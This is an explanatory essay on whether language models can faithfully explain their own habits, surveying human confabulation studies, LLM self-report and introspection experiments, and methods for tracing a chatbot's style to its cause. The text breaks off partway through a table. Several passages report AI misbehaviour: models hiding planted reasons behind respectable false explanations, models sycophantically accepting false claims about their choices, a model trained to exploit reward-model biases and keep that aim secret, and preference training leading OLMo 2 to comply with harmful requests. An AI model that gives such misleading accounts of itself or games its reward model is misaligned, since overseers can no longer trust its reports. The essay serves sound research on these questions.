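Nisbett and Wilson then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, roughly a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect.

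Even those admissions didn't match the real influence. For some of the expected words, no student reported an effect. For another, 2.44 times as many students reported an effect as the pair had probably influenced.

In another study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it had influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

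People may still have some insight into their choices despite these results. A student who said that Tide was well known may have been partly right, since 10% of answers were the expected word even when no word pair prompted it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about.

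Experiments on choice blindness get people to explain choices they didn't make. In the original experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other face. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of these swaps went unnoticed at the time, and some participants gave reasons that were true only of the wrong face. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence, partly from pupil measurements, that people detect some swaps without mentioning them.

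*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with people comparing chatbot answers. The 50 participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the screen showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". So even if ratings caused a chatbot's style, the raters may not be able to explain why they preferred it.

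The comparison with chatbots has limits. People have to remember what they chose, whereas a model can process the exact transcript again. The position of the stockings influenced shoppers moments before they explained their choice, but a chatbot's style may come from training months earlier. Models also learn from explanations people have written, including confabulated ones, so a chatbot could give the same false reasons as a person even if it arrived at them through a completely different process and without believing anything.

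### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation it describes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The paper uses a substitute model that breaks Haiku's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning.

Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, combining "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" into "a sum near 92". The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together the paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

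When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do addition without such guidance.

Style may involve the same split, since fine-tuning on answers in capitals doesn't teach a model to describe how it picked up the habit.

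The addition example is a single transcript, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they also tested whether the features affect the model's output. In a journal citation, the model used the same "6 + 9" features to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced these with "9 + 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the features determine the last digit.

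*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects to this kind of criticism, arguing that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want a justification rather than a mechanism. By that standard Claude gave a good answer, since the school method does show that 95 is correct. But someone who asks about capitals may want to get rid of them, and how to do that depends on the cause. The operator can delete a line from a system prompt in a minute, whereas a habit in the weights may need more training to remove.

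### A poem read aloud

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The response listed six steps, from jotting down words to revision, and included a claim to have "read the poem aloud several times", which the model had no means of doing.

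Some of the other steps are more plausible. Gemini said it had chosen a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhymes in its first lines probably did make similar rhymes more likely later. Planning is also possible for a model. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in about half of the poems they examined, features for possible rhyme words were active in Claude before it began the line.

Comșa and Shanahan still don't count Gemini's account as introspection, because imitation of human writers explains it better than any link to the model's internal states. Some of the account's statements might be true, but Gemini could have written the same account without any planning.

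### Explanations that leave out a planted cause

Researchers can also introduce a cause of a model's behavior and check whether the model mentions it. Hao and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues found that models' written reasoning omitted biases that had affected their answers.

Eftekharizadeh gave small open models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each after the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always wrong. In three models, the sentence raised the share of X answers by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. So the sentence accounted for roughly three in four of those models' X answers.

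The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The sentence about the expert was still in the input, so a model can fail to name a cause even when it has access to the text that describes it.

The expert's opinion may have influenced the explanations without being mentioned in them. To test this, Eftekharizadeh altered the models' internal activity along directions that tracked which answer the expert had named. This had a large effect in one model, but a direction computed from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of it had little to do with the expert's answer. Eftekharizadeh leaves open whether the expert's opinion influenced the explanations at all.

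Hao and colleagues asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. At the start of that reasoning, the researchers inserted a reason to leave out an item that the model almost always included. Some reasons were hostile, such as avoiding Einstein because "I HATE HUMAN". Others were mild, such as that propagandists had misused his name. The researchers then asked the model, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?"

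Without a planted reason, all three models included the expected item in over 99% of lists. The table gives the results with one:

| Model | Item still listed (hostile reason) | Reason admitted (hostile) | Item still listed (mild reason) | Reason admitted (mild) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

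Instead of admitting the planted reason, the models often gave a respectable one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

Some of the rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but in another that they asked it in all 30,000 cases. The rates may therefore include cases where the model had listed the item and had no omission to explain. If so, DeepSeek-R1 might have admitted the mild reason in up to 63% of the lists that omitted the item (35.3 / 56.4). The corresponding figure for hostile reasons would still be only about 7%.

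Some of the evidence is more positive. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain their decisions about a text by editing it so that the decision would change. Larger models were better at finding edits that did this. However, one prompting method produced edits that looked more like human reasoning but were less faithful, because they were less likely to change the decision.

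### From planted causes to style

No published study appears to have checked chatbots' explanations of their own formatting or wording against a known cause. Applying these results to style is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some causes than for others.

A model can probably report a direct instruction to use capitals more easily than an expert's opinion, because the instruction describes the behaviour the user is asking about. A habit from training is probably harder to report than either. If models often fail to name a cause that is in their input, we have little reason to expect them to identify one that isn't, unless they have learned about it in some other way.

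The nearest experiment concerns judgements about writing. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models matched texts to authors of different ages, then explained their reasoning after being told the correct answers. They blamed the texts or the set-up only four times in 603 sessions. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most biased. Similarly, a chatbot could apologise for its em dashes, explain them convincingly and keep using them.

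### Questions that assume the habit

Someone who asks a chatbot why it uses so many em dashes assumes that it uses many. Two Llama models wrote about 40,000 words for Freeburg without using any. If someone asked one of them this question and it replied that dashes create a natural rhythm, it would be explaining a habit it doesn't have.

Models often accept false assumptions in questions. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) examined cases where models had failed to challenge one. When asked directly whether the assumption was true, the models said it was false 51% to 75% of the time. So they often had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it.

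Wu tested whether models would accept a false claim about a choice they had just made. Fifteen models each compared two answers and chose one, then received a message such as "Great, so you preferred Response A" when they had chosen B. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", then, after the false message, explained that A was stronger because it was focused and clear.

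The result also depended on whether the transcript included the model's reasons. In a version of the test where the models at first gave only their choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Four models became significantly worse at detecting the false claim, but six still detected it almost perfectly.

A chatbot could use the transcript in the same way to check a claim about its style. If it has given ten answers in mixed case and a user then asks why it writes in capitals, its input contains the answers that contradict the claim. But if the question is the first message of a new conversation, there are no earlier answers to check. The transcript also can't confirm that the chatbot "always" uses capitals, since it normally covers only one conversation.

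Leading questions don't always make a model agree. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models and found that, with some wordings, most resisted a question that sought agreement with "right?". But they agreed more when the user sounded unsure. A neutral question, such as whether the chatbot tends to use em dashes, allows it to say no, but counting the dashes in its answers is more reliable than asking.

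### Lies and correct guesses

A chatbot can give a false explanation without lying. Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information that the system has, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. A chatbot that has no information about why its developer chose capitals can't misrepresent that information. If its system prompt contains an instruction to use capitals but it says it uses them for legibility, it may be deceiving the user, or it may have failed to connect the instruction with the question.

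Even when a chatbot misleads the user about its prompt, the deception may have started with the operator. An operator could write, "If anyone asks about the capitals, say they are easier to read." Shkolnikov compares such cases to a person reading out a misleading script. The user would be just as misled as if the deception had started with the chatbot.

Hao and colleagues describe their models as concealing the planted reasons. They found strong activity along internal directions associated with deception and sycophancy while the models gave their alternative explanations. This is consistent with concealment but doesn't show that the activity caused the explanations, as Eftekharizadeh's control with scrambled labels illustrates. A well-trained chatbot would also be unlikely to write the hostile reasons even if it weren't concealing anything.

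A chatbot can also give the right explanation without having detected the cause. If it says it writes lists because raters preferred them, it may well be correct, but anyone who has read about preference training could guess the same. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a related distinction between generating a rationale and identifying the source of a decision.

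Nisbett and Wilson thought people's correct explanations were usually guesses of this kind. In one of their studies, students read a moving scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students who had read the scene without the passage predicted much the same effect. If the passage had made the scene more moving, both groups would have been right, because both had guessed what seemed likely.

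## When a model's report about its own habits is accurate

Models sometimes describe their own habits correctly even when they could not have inferred the answer from the conversation or common sense. Most of the evidence concerns habits other than style, and it is much stronger for reports of what a model does than for reports of why it does it.

### Habits learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. One model, trained on examples of choosing gambles over safer options, could later describe its attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking" in a conversation that contained none of its choices. The researchers trained other models to avoid risk, so a stock description of chatbots couldn't have been right for both kinds of model. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025)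 also reports that models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

The other two tasks were writing insecure code and playing a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word without using it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated all three tasks with open models. Their risk-seeking model described itself correctly in 100% of test answers, and the model trained to write insecure code did so in 82% to 85%, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. The model trained on the word game did so in 56% to 72%.

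Some of their questions made this easier. In one, they told the model that it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries and asked which way, so there were only two likely answers. They also report no rates for the untuned models. As a rough substitute, when they altered a model's internal activity using a direction learned from the wrong task, the model gave the "self-aware" answer only 10% to 22% of the time.

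The direction from the right task produced rates close to those from fine-tuning. This suggests a simple way for a self-report to be accurate. If fine-tuning pushes a model towards risk in general, the same push could make it choose gambles and describe itself with the word "risk". The report would be accurate and would depend on what the training changed, without the model having examined anything.

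Either way, the models named a habit and not its origin. "I write insecure code" says nothing about who trained the model or why.

### Reports of what drove a choice

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for something closer to a reason. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a condo. Each shopper compared two options on five attributes and chose the one with the higher score:

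score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ are the option's attributes, such as ceiling height, and ω₁ to ω₅ are the weights the shopper gives them. The researchers drew each ω at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices per shopper but never the ω values.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and worked out from these how much importance each attribute actually had. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the stated and actual importance:

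| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the control for common sense, which was almost no help. Reports with a correlation of 0.54 accounted for about 29% of the variation in the actual figures, and those with a correlation of 0.74 accounted for about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues put the best result for people on this kind of task at a correlation of about 0.80.

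The researchers trained the models to report on half the shoppers and tested them on the other half, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. The training also helped the models report preferences they already had. For shoppers who hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. Common sense might explain more of this result, because a model's ordinary beliefs about what shoppers want are easier to guess than random numbers.

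A model that says it chose a condo mainly for its low ceilings can therefore be explaining its choice faithfully. But Macbeth prefers low ceilings because a random number generator produced a negative number, and the training examples didn't contain that fact.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. When the models learned the choices, they may also have learned to state the matching preferences without inspecting their internal states.

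### Adapters that bring out a description

Other researchers have trained models to describe how fine-tuning changed them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with an adapter, a small set of added weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a larger scale. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a Llama model to have known habits, such as mentioning tidal pools whatever the topic. They then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its own habit, and tested it on models that weren't used to train it.

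Other researchers had trained one of these test models to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Without the adapter, it reported 2 of its 52 habits. With the adapter, it reported 16 over 100 questions, but never the aim behind all of them, which was to get high scores from reward models. The test was hard because the adapter had learned to report only one habit per model and the model had learned to keep its aim secret. Still, getting a model to list its habits evidently doesn't ensure that it will report the aim they share.

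The adapter also produces false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models without the habits it had learned to report, the models often reported such habits anyway.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested this adapter on habits of format and language, among others. One of their Qwen models answered entirely in French whenever the prompt contained a certain code. Another formatted its answers like a computer terminal session when the user added a personal aside. Across seven hidden habits, the adapter's success rate ranged from nearly perfect to zero. Where it failed completely, more than 95% of its reports named a wrong habit.

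Kutsyk and Zieliński then trained a separate adapter for each model. They compared the model's internal activity on its own fine-tuning prompts with its activity on ordinary prompts, and trained the adapter to keep the difference active while the model answered questions about itself. The method detected all seven habits and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. It requires the fine-tuning data, which anyone could read to find the French answers. But in some reports the models also predicted wider misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the data, so they weren't only repeating what was in it.

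As a side effect of the method, strengthening the activity associated with French could make a model answer in French instead of saying that it writes in French. Kutsyk and Zieliński had to add a second term to the training to keep the answers in plain English. A model tuned to write in capitals might likewise respond in capitals when asked about its habits, without mentioning that it writes that way.

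### Concepts inserted into a model

In all these experiments, researchers changed a model by training it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey changed a model's internal activity directly while it was answering, so that he knew in advance what a correct report would be.

One of the inserted concepts was capital letters. Lindsey recorded the activity of Claude Opus 4.1 on a prompt that contained text in capitals, then subtracted its activity on a control prompt to get an "all caps" vector. He told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" into its activity, added the vector and asked whether it noticed one. The model said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported noticing something before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

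Lindsey had picked this example because it was striking. In a systematic test with 50 randomly chosen words, the model detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never reported detecting anything. The insertions also didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

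The explanation beforehand seems to have helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the insertion. A user who asks a chatbot about its capitals doesn't give it such an explanation first.

Later work gives stronger evidence that models can detect a disturbance than that they can identify it. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as the trained assistant, which they take as a sign that later training brings out most of the ability. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that the open models they examined could often detect that something was odd without being able to identify the concept. In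 those cases, the models tended to name common, concrete things that nobody had inserted. Another reason for caution is that Singh and colleagues found that unusual wording alone can make open models report tampering.

### The planted word

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the same answer showed both access to an internal state and confabulation. The model read a sentence and had to reply with the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually said it was an accident.

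In a second version, Lindsey inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity before the planted reply. The model then often accepted the word as its own and explained why bread had come to mind. In one case it gave a reason, recognised that it was bizarre and took it back.

The visible conversation was the same in both versions, so the text can't have caused the difference in answers. Inserting the concept after the planted word didn't have the same effect. The model must therefore have been comparing the word with its own earlier activity, which is a form of access to an internal state. This comparison worked best in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

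The explanation was still false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the inclination towards it. The model had information about the inclination but not about its source, and it made up a plausible story. People in the choice-blindness experiments also defended choices they hadn't made, but there the experimenter swapped the photograph without changing their preferences.

A chatbot asked about its capitals could make the same mistake, correctly reporting that it tends to use them and then inventing a reason.

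The planted-word effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1, whereas the model noticed inserted concepts best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. A model that reports one kind of internal state reliably may therefore be unreliable about another.

### Which states a model can put into words

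Some of a model's internal activity may be easier for it to report than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have a privileged set of representations that they can report and reason with deliberately. The paper compares this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in people. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the human case with someone who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

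The researchers identify these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. In mathematics, a Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the tool measures how internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", while most of its processing remains inaccessible. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), an outside commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache say these representations lie in a band of intermediate layers.

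If this is right, a habit could affect a model's writing without being represented in a form the model can report. Shenoy and colleagues saw something similar in a Qwen model that had a habit of adding a safety warning to every sentence. When the model answered a question about itself, words related to the warnings appeared in its internal activity but faded before the last layers, and it didn't mention the habit. With an adapter attached, those words lasted through the final layers and appeared in the answer.

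### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A sceptic can accept that some self-reports are accurate and still deny that they come from any special knowledge. The model may have inferred the habit from its own earlier answers, or learned from public writing that chatbots in general have it. A chatbot that says it overuses em dashes could be repeating a common complaint from the web.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares nine models' descriptions of themselves with people's ratings of them, and the result fits this objection. The descriptions and ratings were unrelated or went in opposite directions for every trait except verbosity. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it the most guarded of the nine. Verbosity is the trait closest to surface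 style, but people complain about wordy chatbots too, so the models may have learned the answer from those complaints.

To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, researchers can give another model the same information and see whether it predicts the first model's behaviour equally well. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own responses, and each did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same responses. Song and colleagues objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. They found no further advantage for self-prediction once they accounted for similarity.

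Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader version of the test. They measured nine kinds of behaviour, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, in nine models, three of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model then predicted how often it would show the behaviour in various situations. The table compares these predictions with others that didn't draw on any special knowledge:

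| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| model about itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| model about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
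| other models about themselves, given the exact questions (averaged) | 0.35 |
| other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. The averaged figures have an unfair advantage, because averaging several predictions removes some of their random error. A fairer test is whether each model's answers match its own behaviour better than they match other models' behaviour. The answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, a difference of only 0.02.

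This result would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing special to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to each model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others', and c is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 56%. The actual estimates ranged from about 4% for which subjects a model finds hard to about 97% for some tasks in which models act as agents. So some behaviours were largely specific to the model, but the models' reports mostly failed to reflect this.

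Models did predict harmful behaviour less often when the question named them, at rates about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is less reliable than the rest.

These findings are consistent with the fine-tuning experiments. Betley and Plunkett trained models to differ from an ordinary chatbot in a known way, and the models' reports reflected the change. Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about tendencies that arose in normal development and varied between situations. They suggest that while a model is producing a single answer, nothing in it represents how often it shows such a tendency, so it may have no rate to report. They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make some predictions about themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour,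 so the predictions partly described how they used to behave.

### Asking about capitals

A search found no study that asked a model tuned to write in capitals to describe or explain that habit. The nearest case is probably Kutsyk and Zieliński's model that switched to French.

Capitals would make a good test. Nearly all chatbots write in mixed case, so a model that writes in capitals would describe its style wrongly if it relied on general knowledge of chatbots. That knowledge would often give the right answer about lists or em dashes. The models from Tan and colleagues' experiments would be suitable, since they learned to write in capitals from maths answers that never mentioned capitals.

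A model fine-tuned to write in capitals would also answer in capitals, so after its first word it could read the habit off its own reply. Researchers could avoid this by asking it, in a new conversation, what percentage of its writing is in capitals, and having it answer with only a number. Bozoukov and colleagues used this method to have models rate the security of the models' own code. Researchers should also ask the original model the same question, as Plunkett and colleagues did in their control. If only the tuned model gave a high number, the report would depend on something that fine-tuning had changed.

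The model might still get the number right by computing how it would begin an ordinary answer and detecting the capitals there. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility about Binder's experiment and call it a very limited kind of introspection. It would be enough to report the habit correctly, but not its cause.

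## How to find out what causes a style

Suppose a parcel company's chatbot answers every question in capitals, and when a customer asks why, it says it does so "for clarity". The company and all figures about its chatbot are invented for illustration. To find the cause, someone has to change one thing at a time and count how many answers are still in capitals. They also need a rule for what counts as an answer in capitals, such as at least 80% of letters in upper case, and should choose it before looking at the answers.

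### A test for each possible cause

| Possible cause | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | remove it, or reword one line at a time | capitals stop when the responsible line goes |
| Earlier messages | start a new conversation | the first answer is in mixed case |
| User's letter case | ask the same questions in capitals, mixed case and lower case | capitals follow the user's letter case |
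| App or its settings | call the same model through the API | answers from the API are in mixed case |
| Later training | give the same text to the base and tuned versions | only the tuned version writes in capitals |
| Particular examples or a reward | retrain without them | capitals fall by more than after a random removal |
| Concern for clarity | ask questions where clarity matters more or less | capitals increase with the need for clarity |

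The customer first asks 20 questions in mixed case, each in a new conversation, and gets 19 answers in capitals. The same questions get 18 answers in capitals when written in lower case, and 20 when written in capitals. So neither the customer's earlier messages nor the letter case of the questions is the main cause. A new conversation may still contain the company's greeting and the customer's saved settings, so either could be the cause.

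The customer can call only the standard model through the API, not the company's fine-tuned version. The standard model writes none of its 20 answers in capitals, so something the company added is probably responsible. But this test removed the company's prompt, fine-tuning and app all at once, so it doesn't show which one is.

The company can separate them by changing the line "Write like a station announcer" in its system prompt. Replacing it with a line of similar length, such as "Write like a helpful colleague," is a better test than deleting it, because deleting it would also shorten the prompt.

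When researchers compare a base model with its tuned version, they should give both exactly the same text, with the conversation written out as ordinary text because the base model has to receive it that way. Comparing versions saved between training stages can narrow the cause down further. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after preference training and found that it had learned during that stage to put section titles in bold.

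### Telling a real change from chance

The company changes the line to "Write like a radio presenter." and capitals fall from 19 answers in 20 to 15. If the change made no real difference, the gap between the two rates would have a standard error of about:

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the combined rate, 34 out of 40 or 85%, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. The standard error is 11 percentage points, so the gap of 20 points is less than two standard errors. By an exact calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. With 95 answers in 100 against 75 in 100, the gap is the same but the standard error is 5 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 1,000 tries.

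If both prompts get the same questions, the company can instead count the questions whose answers changed style. Suppose 22 answers out of 100 went from capitals to mixed case and 2 went the other way. If the prompts were equally likely to produce capitals, each change would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 28,000 tries. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, which *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) used to check its results.

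Researchers should count answers rather than words. Once an answer has started in capitals, the rest usually follows, so 200 capitalized words from one answer are closer to one observation than to 200. A small sample can also miss a style that the model does use. If a model uses capitals in 14% of its answers, there is about a 5% chance that none of 20 answers will contain them. Running more tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. With seven independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 30%.

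### When two causes are involved

The company had also fine-tuned its model on old support messages stored in capitals. To separate this from the announcer line, it needs to test all four combinations, with 50 answers for each. The last two columns show two possible sets of illustrative results:

| Model | Prompt | If either cause is enough | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | colleague | 0 | 0 |
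| original | announcer | 47 | 2 |
| fine-tuned | colleague | 46 | 3 |
| fine-tuned | announcer | 49 | 47 |

If either the announcer line or the fine-tuning is enough to produce capitals, replacing the line in the live chatbot only reduces capitals from 49 to 46. The company might conclude that the line has no effect, although it produces capitals almost every time with the original model. If capitals require both, replacing the line reduces them from 47 to 3, and the line looks like the whole cause. Going back to the original model instead would make the fine-tuning look like the whole cause.

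A single number distinguishes the two cases:

interaction = (rate with both − rate with fine-tuning only) − (rate with announcer only − rate with neither)

The interaction between the two causes would be zero if their effects added up. It is −88 points if either cause alone is enough and +84 points if both are needed.

Xiao and Aranguri found a case of two causes acting together. Before preference training, OLMo 2 almost never complied with a set of harmful requests. Afterwards it complied about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused without one. Someone who tested only the trained model without the instruction, or only the earlier model with it, would have missed the problem.

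### Testing "for clarity"

If the chatbot used capitals for clarity, it should use them more when clarity matters more. The company should test this with the radio presenter prompt, which produces capitals in 75% of answers, so the rate can go up or down. With the announcer prompt, nearly every answer is already in capitals, so the rate has little room to go up.

Questions that ask for evacuation instructions are a poor test, because people often write warnings in capitals even though they need to be clear. A better comparison is between assembly steps for someone learning English and limericks about parcels, since both are normally in mixed case but only the steps have to be clear. Telling the chatbot that capitals are hard to read would also be a mistake, because it might take that as a request to stop using them.

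Suppose a chatbot writes 38 of 50 sets of steps in capitals and does the same for 37 of 50 limericks. This gives no sign that clarity affects the choice, although a test this small could easily miss a difference of 10 percentage points.

Even a constant rate wouldn't rule out clarity as a reason for the announcer style, because a manager might have chosen the style to make all the answers clearer. A researcher could confirm that only by asking the manager or checking the company's records.

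The company can also test whether a chatbot's explanation for its capitals depends on what caused them. It could make one chatbot write in capitals through a direct instruction and another through fine-tuning, then compare how often each says "for clarity".

### Tracing an answer to training text

People with access to the training data can look for the source of an answer directly. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between an answer and everything an OLMo model was trained on. The largest OLMo 2 model was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data for fine-tuning and preference training. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report that tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. The tool is this fast because its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows,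 so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

OLMoTrace looks for the longest matches, keeps those made up of the rarest tokens and shows the documents that contain them. If the parcel company had such a tool, it might find "YOUR PARCEL IS WITH THE DRIVER" word for word in the old support messages. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as having caused the answer, so the match would be a good lead but not proof. The model could also have learned capitals from the support messages and then written a sentence that isn't in any of them.

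Exact matching also fails if the text has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Letter case should cause the same difficulty, because "PARCEL" and "parcel" are different tokens. The company could therefore search for each sentence in both capitals and mixed case. A match only in mixed case would suggest that the wording and the capitals came from different places.

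### Estimating the influence of training examples

An influence score doesn't depend on matching words. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines it as how far giving a training example more or less weight changes a chosen behaviour. For the parcel chatbot, the behaviour φ could be the log-probability that an answer starts in capitals. One small training step on example z changes φ by about:

−η ∇φ(θ) · ∇L_z(θ)

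L_z is the loss on that example and η is the learning rate. The score is positive if the step that makes the example more likely also makes capitals more likely. A support message in capitals would probably score high even if it shared no phrases with the chatbot's answers.

This formula covers only one step, and adding up such estimates over a whole training run can be misleading. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effect of removing data or changing its weight. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) did find examples that raised or lowered the rate of harmful behaviour after training, but its influence scores didn't show what made those examples influential or how different kinds of example interact.

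Retraining provides a direct check. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the 378,341 preference pairs in OLMo 2's training data by a cheaper method. For each pair, they computed the difference between the model's internal activity on the preferred answer and on the rejected one, then measured how closely it matched the change in behaviour they wanted to explain. They changed 30,000 pairs at a time and trained the model again, starting from the version before preference training. The table shows how often it then complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction:

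| Change to the training data | Rate |
|---|---|
| none | 7.63% |
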